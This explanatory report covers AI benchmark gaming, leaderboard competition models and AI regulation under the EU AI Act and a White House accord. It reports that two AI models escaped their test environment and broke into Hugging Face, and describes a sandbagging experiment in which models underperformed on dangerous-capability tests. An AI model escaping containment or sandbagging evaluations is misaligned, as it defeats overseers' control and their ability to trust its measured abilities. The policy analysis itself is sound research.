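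The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million. In the worked example, a fine that size would make even the €240 million improvement worth paying for.

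Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. In September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

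It is less clear that the Commission can check developers' work, and a fine of €600 million won't deter a developer that expects its violations to go unnoticed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

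### Rules that arrived late

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives August 2, 2028, as the new date for high-risk AI built into other products. The firm says the delay was meant to give officials more time to write the standards, tools and guidelines that businesses would need.

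A law can sometimes change faster than a test. The Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI, in November 2025. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Eight months is quick for legislation. ARC Prize took about a year to replace the second version of its puzzles with the third, and IIHS took about five years to start rating the passenger side in its small-overlap test. But moving a deadline is much easier than writing a good test, and the EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

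The same amendment added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. A company can't make up for breaking either ban by doing well elsewhere. Leaderboards have no equivalent, so a model that produces such material can still rank first for coding.

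### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding".

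The accord had no deadlines until the companies met with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

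According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible goal after the Hugging Face break-in. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

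The accord resembles a compliance rule because it sets the same tasks and deadlines for every signatory. But it carries no legal penalty, so a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter if it wants government contracts. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which gives the signatories some reason to show that self-regulation can work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

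### Which rules are binding, and which are static

The rules in force or planned in December 2026 only partly fit the common description of rules as binding but static and leaderboards as voluntary but adaptable.

| Rule | Legally binding | How fixed it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Yes | Flexible, because the "state of the art" changes without a new law |
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | Yes | A fixed number, which the Commission can amend |
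| Code of Practice | No, but signing helps a developer show compliance | Fixed text that its sponsors can update |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | The duties are in the Act, but officials are still preparing standards |
| Bans on the two kinds of sexual image | Yes, since December 2, 2026 | Static |
| White House accord | No | Fixed dates, with much of the content left to the companies |

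The EU had good reason not to write a particular benchmark into the evaluation duty. If it had passed a law in August 2024 imposing extra duties on any model that scored above 50% on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o would have been exempt, with a score of 33.2%. By August 2026 the top score was 95.0%, and developers' legal duties would have depended on a flawed benchmark that OpenAI had told them to stop using.

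Flexible wording also lets a developer choose tests that suit its model and argue that they reflect the state of the art, much as it chooses benchmarks for an announcement. The Commission can disagree, but its small staff then has to make the case one model at a time. A fixed test would be easier to enforce and would let outsiders compare the results.

### A warning about benchmarks in law

Seven researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which advises EU policymakers on science, have warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks in regulation. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), lists several uses of benchmarks under the AI Act. Benchmarks will inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and will help the Commission decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk.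 The paper presents the researchers' own views, not the Commission's.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications that criticised benchmarks. One problem they describe is that a system can pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. For example, an image classifier identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but most of the positive images showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The classifier was detecting the tube, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. A regulator with a pass mark might have approved the system, although it was worst at finding the patients who still needed treatment.

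Regulation also gives developers a reason to score badly on purpose, which the review calls sandbagging. Developers want the highest possible scores on a leaderboard, but if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings extra legal duties, they may prefer a low one. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on tests of harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but it is not evidence that any company has done it to avoid regulation.

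The AI Act's computing threshold is harder to game by making a model answer badly, because bad answers don't change how much computing power was used to train it. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Newer methods can make a model more capable without a larger training run, so some dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

Even an honest score can be hard for a regulator to verify. One study in the review examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Another found that developers had reported how much their training data overlapped with the test data for only nine of 30 models. Evaluations can also take weeks or months, by which time a developer may have released a new model.

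Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances that policymakers want. They deliberately collected papers about faults in benchmarks, so their review can't show how common those faults are. It covers publications only up to the end of 2024. But its main conclusion doesn't require most benchmarks to be bad, because if a court might have to decide whether a company owes €600 million, one undetected flaw in the test could be enough to cause an injustice.

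The researchers want regulators to keep using benchmarks. They recommend developing standard ways to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust, rather than making everyone use the same benchmarks. They also suggest adding other methods, such as paying outsiders to find faults. Their advice seems right, given how soon OpenAI had to retract its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### A legal floor with a ranking above it

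A government could combine the two approaches by banning the sale of models below a minimum standard and letting an independent body rank the rest. Here is how that would work with the numbers from the earlier example:

| Starting point | Fine below 70 | Ranking only | Sales ban below 70, plus ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 50, €1 million per point | Both stop at 70 | They may go past 70 | Both reach 70 and may go further |
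| Both at 30, €6 million per point | Both stay at 30 and pay the fine | Both stay at 30 | Both reach 70 or leave the market |

A ban on AI systems that fall below a minimum standard protects users even when all the competing systems are poor, while a leaderboard gives good developers a reason to exceed that minimum. Cars are already subject to both legal standards and safety ratings, and Volvo's four-star S40 showed how far a carmaker could exceed the legal minimum.

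If the same test decides both who may sell and who ranks first, developers have more reason to game it. A regulator could reduce this risk by using private, regularly changed tests for the legal minimum and leaving the public ranking to an independent organiser. A strict minimum could also drive out small developers that can't afford the safety work, leaving less competition for first place.

No AI safety score is reliable enough to set a legal minimum. Crash-test ratings have been shown to be connected with road deaths, but a developer can raise its score on many AI safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model. For now, governments would do better to base most of the legal minimum on developers' conduct. They could ban a few specific harms outright and require developers to evaluate their models, report serious incidents and give regulators access. The AI Act already does much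 of this.

The ranking above that minimum is less developed. Voluntary scorecards such as the AI Safety Index grade companies, but they depend on what companies choose to publish. The AI Office could help by publishing some evaluation results in a common format, leaving out details that would help people misuse the models. The six companies in the White House accord could also help by asking their auditors to run at least one test in common. If each company hires its own auditor and agrees on its own tests, outsiders won't be able to compare the six reports, even if the companies publish them.

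## What the cases share and what models of competition explain

The table compares the main AI contests, leaderboards and scorecards from the earlier sections. The last column rates the evidence that the test, rather than ordinary competition, led developers to make the change.

| Case | Organiser | Prize | What developers changed | Gaming or disputed advantage | Organiser's answer | Evidence that the test caused the change |
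|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | IBM, which also competed | Publicity and prize money | Built chess hardware and tuned it for one opponent | IBM withheld the machine's earlier games | Refused a rematch | Strong |
| Watson | *Jeopardy!*'s producers | Publicity and $1 million | Built a question-answering system and betting strategies | Very fast buzzing | None | Strong |
| Switchboard | NIST | Research funding and standing | Developed new speech techniques | Later teams tuned systems on the test set | None known | Fairly strong |
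| TREC | NIST | Research standing | Improved search methods and shared failures | None known | New queries each year | Moderate, mostly from a survey |
| ImageNet | University researchers | Research standing | Adopted deep neural networks | Baidu's extra submissions | Excluded Baidu for a year | Moderate, as speech researchers had already begun the shift |
| Arena | A company that sells to developers | Publicity and customers | Tuned models to voters' tastes | Private variants and Meta's special Maverick | Provisional scores and a rule that tested and released models must match | Strong for Maverick, weaker for the rest |
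| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Academics with OpenAI, then Scale AI | Sales and publicity | Improved coding models and agent tools | Some models had memorised fixes | OpenAI withdrew its support for both | Moderate, as customers wanted better coding anyway |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Publicity | Little that outsiders can see | OpenAI had most of the solutions | Disclosure and held-out problems | Weak |
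| ARC-AGI | ARC Prize | Prize money and publicity | Contestants built cheap, open systems | Disputed test setups | New versions and verified scores | Strong for contestants, weak for large companies |
| Transparency Index | Stanford-led researchers | Reputation | Disclosed new facts | Vague or easy disclosures | Stricter questions | Strong for cheap disclosures |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Reputation | Answered surveys and published some policies | Policies that companies may not follow | Grades for conduct as well as documents | Weak to moderate |

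The evidence of influence is strongest where a developer visibly did something for the test, as when IBM hired a team to beat Kasparov. It is weaker where the test rewarded something customers already wanted. Companies would have improved their coding models without SWE-bench, though perhaps not by training them on Python bug reports.

No row shows a company making a large sacrifice for a good result. Deep Blue was expensive, but it brought IBM enormous publicity, and companies lost little from the facts they disclosed for the Transparency Index. Developers seem to respond when the reward outweighs the sacrifice. Two papers from 2026 use game theory to model what happens when several developers reason this way at once.

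### Why a race for first place may not settle

Chen and colleagues treat a leaderboard as a game. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality, which the developers know but the organiser doesn't. A developer can raise its score by paying for preparation that helps only on the test. Each place in the ranking brings a reward, such as new customers, so

payoff = reward for rank − cost of preparation

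Models of competition can show whether the game between developers has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose developer A's model scores 80 without preparation and developer B's scores 78. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and each added point costs 1. Scores are whole numbers, and A wins ties. The table shows each developer's best reply to the other's latest score. The developer replying chooses its total spending from scratch each time.

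| Who replies | New score | Total cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 81 | 3 | 7 |
| A | 81 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 82 | 4 | 6 |
| A | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … |
| B | 87 | 9 | 1 |
| A | 87 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 0 | 10 |

Once A reaches 87, B would need 88 to win, which costs as much as the prize is worth, so B gives up. A then has no reason to pay for preparation and returns to 80. That makes 81 worthwhile for B again, and the cycle restarts.

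No other pair of efforts is stable. The developer in second place earns nothing, so it should spend nothing. If B is second, A doesn't need to spend anything either, but B could then win with 81. If A is second, B needs only 81 to stay ahead, and A could then take first place by spending 1 to match it.

The general result depends on neighbours in the ranking. Doing no preparation is stable if, for every model below the top,

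cost of overtaking the next model up ≥ extra reward for the higher place

If this fails for even one pair, the game has no equilibrium. In the example, B gives up 3 to overtake and gains 10. If B's model had started at 70, B would have had to give up 11, and neither developer would have prepared. The same would happen if second place were worth 8, because B would be giving up 3 to gain 2.

The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks "induce games for which no Nash equilibrium" exists, but the theorem proves this only for cases where overtaking a competitor takes little effort compared with the reward. Chen and colleagues expect this condition to hold on saturated tests such as MMLU and on very hard ones such as Humanity's Last Exam, because models' scores are close together on both.

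Organisers may be able to influence the rewards, though they can't set them. If Arena listed statistically tied models as joint first, a company would have less to gain from a lead of two points. Publishing groups of coding systems instead of exact ranks, as Liu and colleagues propose, would work the same way.

The theorem also doesn't cover developers who choose their efforts at random. Suppose that fractions of a point are allowed, and that each developer does nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise aims for a random score between 80 and 88. If B aims for 84, it wins 60% of the time, so it gains 6 on average and spends 6. If A aims for 84, it also gains 6 on average but spends only 4. The average payoff is 0 for B and 2 for A whichever score in that range they aim for, so neither can do better by changing its behaviour.

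This outcome is stable but bad, because A has the better model yet comes first only 52% of the time, and the two developers together spend an average of 8 competing for a prize of 10. Chen and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard's main danger is endless competition rather than a stable but wrong ranking. In this example, though, the developers' random choices form a stable pattern of behaviour that produces a wrong ranking almost half the time.

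### Giving every model the same practice

The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model equal practice before testing it. Because practice has diminishing returns, a developer that has prepared in secret gains less from its head start, and any further gain takes more effort.

In the example, suppose the organiser's tuning raises the scores to 90 and 88, and each further point now costs 4. B would have to spend 12 to reach 91 but would win only 10, so it leaves its model unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that more tuning never makes overtaking easier. If enough tuning makes overtaking cost at least as much as it gains, the only equilibrium in which developers don't randomise is one where nobody prepares, and the ranking follows underlying quality.

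They illustrate this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for quality and trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples. When the organiser did no tuning, at least one model could overtake the next size up with 18 extra steps. After 3,000 steps of tuning by the organiser, even the easiest overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

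The figure of 384,668 steps is an extrapolation from fitted curves to more than a hundred times the length of the experiment, so it shows that overtaking became very hard but not exactly how hard. Chen and colleagues also estimate that if a developer were willing to run up to 1,000 steps to gain a higher place, about four steps of tuning would deter the most likely challenger. Four steps use only 32 examples, and an organiser would be unwise to rely on so little tuning without trying it on models from different companies.

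Zhang and colleagues tested equal practice more broadly, on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between each pair of benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With equal practice, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

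This is good evidence that uneven preparation had been distorting the rankings. But the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks can agree without measuring what users need.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on four collections of 1,000 examples. Its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 percentage points between collections. An organiser who chooses the practice material could therefore favour one company's model, by accident or on purpose.

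Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then answers each test question several times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one. When they applied this to a base mathematics model and several versions of it trained for reasoning, the reasoning versions' average lead of 27 points almost disappeared. Some versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage.

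The model practises on the test questions, but without their answers. As a check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a test and found that the models did almost as well on the other half.

These results support the idea that much apparent progress comes from familiarity with the test. But equal practice has a drawback, because customers get the model without the organiser's training. If a company has already trained its model to answer such questions, the customer benefits from that preparation. Tune-before-test is therefore most useful to people who plan to adapt a model, while an ordinary test better measures the product as sold.

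### Would closed-model developers allow it?

To tune a model before testing it, a benchmark organiser needs either the model's parameters or a service that lets customers train it. OpenAI is closing its self-service training service. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. An organiser would then need a special arrangement with the company.

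Other companies are more open. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, reports that business customers can still train Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. This access may not include each company's newest model, and the services might train the models differently, which would undermine the equal treatment.

In the game, the developer with the best model should welcome tune-before-test. A would win 10 without spending anything, instead of averaging 2, while B would get nothing either way. Real companies have other concerns, such as the risk that extra training will weaken a model's safeguards, and they may be unsure that their model is the best. Arena has persuaded companies to accept conditions in return for a launch-day score. A popular leaderboard might therefore get them to allow tuning, but a new one probably couldn't.

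Tune-before-test also wouldn't solve several of the problems in the first table. Tuning won't remove a SWE-bench fix that a model has memorised. The method can't correct a faulty answer key, and it doesn't stop a company from testing 27 variants and publishing only the highest score.

### When rivals become alike and when they specialise

Yatong Chen and colleagues reduce quality to one number, but a developer also has to decide what its model should be good at. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Yiling Chen (2026) model how developers divide their investment among skills such as coding and writing. Each developer tries to maximize the number of comparisons it wins against rivals, minus its costs. The leaderboard gives each skill a weight that is the same for every developer.

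Developers with identical abilities to turn money into model skills can settle on identical models. If their abilities are only similar, their models will be similar too, as long as small differences between the companies don't cause large changes in what they invest.

Developers specialise when each has a large enough advantage in a different skill. In one of the paper's examples, coding and writing have equal weight. Developer A gets four times as much coding skill as B from the same investment, and B has the same advantage in writing. Returns diminish, and each unit of investment costs the equivalent of 1/18 of a full win rate. In the stable outcome, A puts one unit into coding and nothing into writing, while B does the reverse. Each then wins two-thirds of comparisons in its own skill and one-third in the other.

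At that point, spending a little more on coding would bring A just enough extra wins to cover the cost. The same money spent on writing would bring in only half its cost, so A doesn't invest in writing, and B doesn't invest in coding for the same reason.

However, a shared test can also lead developers with different abilities to build similar models. In another example, two developers invest in entirely different kinds of work, but their models end up with almost the same balance of skills. This is because the leaderboard gives one skill 65% of the weight, and each company's cheapest way of winning happens to produce mostly that skill.

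A stable outcome exists in this game if returns diminish fast enough. Raman and colleagues show that it can disappear when a slight lead brings an almost certain win, which connects their work to Chen and colleagues' race. A model with a small lead on Arena wins few extra battles, so a company that cares about its share of wins gains very little from passing a close rival, while one that wants to advertise first place gains a lot. The same leaderboard can produce either kind of competition, depending on whether customers look at the scores or only at the ranking.

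### What Arena and OpenRouter data show

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. To find the relative strengths and weaknesses of each developer's best model, they removed the effects of the model's overall strength and of each category's difficulty.

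Developers had not all settled on the same strengths. Across all pairs, developers' profiles were about as similar as random shuffling would produce, although some companies resembled each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at following instructions. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the developer stayed above or below its expected score in every quarter, but specialisation weakened later in the period.

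Developers also tended to improve more in the categories where they were weak. When a company replaced its best model, each extra 10 points by which it had trailed the leader in a category was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in that category. Luck can produce part of such a pattern, because the successor to a model with an unluckily low rating will seem to have improved more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed. It is based on only 12 developers, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 3.3 to 9.5 points.

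Meanwhile, from July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%.

Evidence about actual use comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. Use also became less concentrated. The "effective number" of model developers, which counts companies but gives little weight to those with tiny shares, grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. For example, four companies with equal shares would count as 4, but if one had 70% and the others 10% each, they would count as 1.9.

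Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows leaderboards caused the changes. Companies hire each other's staff, read the same research and hear similar complaints from customers, so they could have caught up with one another without Arena. The gaps may also be narrowing partly because voters can't see the difference between two good answers, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. In that case, ratings will converge even if the models' abilities on difficult tasks do not.

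OpenRouter's customers, who have chosen a service that makes switching easy, are probably also more adventurous than most. People who use ChatGPT through its own website don't appear in the data.

### Why people use rankings they distrust

Both games assume that rank or winning has value, but neither explains why people who know about the gaming would still reward it. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Three worked on language processing, two on how people use computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student, all recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal referrals.

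Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. Seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned Meta's Maverick. One participant described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess that reduces the number of models to try.

The claim that all eight both distrusted leaderboards and used them is doubtful. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewers showed everyone examples. The paper's chart shows both distrust and use for only six. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. All eight preferred public voting to fixed tests, though five recognised that people could manipulate the votes.

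The three language researchers gave a better explanation of why a ranking can still influence researchers who no longer trust it. All of them said that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the highest-scoring models. A researcher who thinks a ranking is nonsense may still use its top model, because leaving it out could get their paper rejected. The researchers in the other fields did not feel this pressure.

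Buyers who use a ranking as a shortlist also give developers a reason to try to climb it. Suppose 1,000 sceptical buyers each test the top five models and choose the one that suits them best. None of them believes that the first model is better than the fifth, but the company in sixth place has no chance of selling to any of them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the reward jumps between fifth and sixth place, so companies will compete hardest there.

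We can't tell from eight researchers in one circle how common any of this is, and none of them was buying software for a large company. The technology chiefs in the survey Ganhotra cites are closer to that market, and they routinely used outside scores. Seven of the eight researchers relied on colleagues' recommendations, which may also have come partly from leaderboards the colleagues had read.

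### How well the theories fit the cases

The race that Chen and colleagues model closely resembles the one between Microsoft, Google and Baidu on ImageNet in early 2015. The model also fits the Transparency Index, where companies kept their most valuable information secret.

A model that treats test preparation as wasted effort fits less well where the preparation also improved the product. IBM's work for *Jeopardy!*, for example, made its system better at TREC's questions. By contrast, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared programmers who gained access to Claude Fable 5 with others over the same period, and found that Fable 5's higher benchmark scores did not bring a matching increase in finished work. Companies might have tuned the model to the tests, but the time people need to review code could also have limited how much they finished.

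Competition for a single ranking also can't explain why a company would enter a model that has no hope of winning. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it put open-weight models on Arena that were clearly weaker than its best closed ones. Hays and colleagues suggest that companies compete for first place in many smaller groups, such as open-weight models or cheap ones. Both this and IBM's decision to compete on transparency resemble the specialisation that Raman and colleagues describe.

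But Raman and colleagues assume everyone faces the same weights. In practice, developers choose which tests to advertise, so a developer can seem to specialise just by advertising the test it did best on.

Combining many tests into one ranking limits that choice, but it doesn't necessarily prevent gaming. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each set of questions as a voter and each model as a candidate, then studies how many sets a developer must train on to put its model first. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest number. But a rich developer doesn't need to find it, because it could train on every set.

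In Chen and colleagues' model, developers choose only once. In Raman and colleagues' model, they invest repeatedly, but each considers only its current payoff. Real companies can lose future business if someone catches them gaming a test. Suppose gaming a test brings in 10 now but carries a 30% chance of exposure, after which the company would lose 5 in each of the next eight rounds. The expected loss is 12, so the company does better by not gaming the test. Baidu's dismissal of its team leader suggests that it feared this kind of damage. Meta's experience is less reassuring for organisers, because it was back in fourth place on Arena by November 2026.

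**Retired tests.** Both theories assume that a test stays in use. If first place in the earlier example is worth 1 a month for ten months, replacing the test after two months cuts its total value from 10 to 2, and B will no longer spend 3 to win it. General improvements would still help on the next test, so frequent replacement mainly discourages narrow preparation. ARC Prize's new versions probably have some of this effect. But each new test can introduce new mistakes, as SWE-bench Pro did.

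In Chen and colleagues' theory, the organiser wants only a correct ranking at a low cost. Arena also sells evaluations and feedback to developers. If an organiser received a fifth of the 8 that A and B spend on average, it would lose 1.6 by ending their race. That gives it a reason to prefer a moderate amount of racing to none, though it might still end the race to protect its reputation. There is no evidence that Arena has rejected a remedy to protect its sales. FrontierMath fits the theory even less well, because OpenAI, a competitor, paid for the test and owned most of it.

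**Goods no buyer rewards.** In Raman and colleagues' game, a skill with no weight gets no investment and improves only if work on another skill also improves it. Sometimes a skill goes unrewarded because the tests don't measure it. Dave and colleagues used 24 real benchmarks to set the pace of change in their simulation, and none of them measured communication, which users plainly care about. Someone could write that test, and customers would have a reason to look at the results.

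Protection for whistleblowers is a harder problem because first place would bring in almost no customers, even if an organiser could measure it perfectly. Tune-before-test can't help, since it makes a ranking more accurate without making anyone care about it. Somebody has to penalise developers for doing badly, as with the fine and the sales ban in the earlier example of two developers with safety scores.
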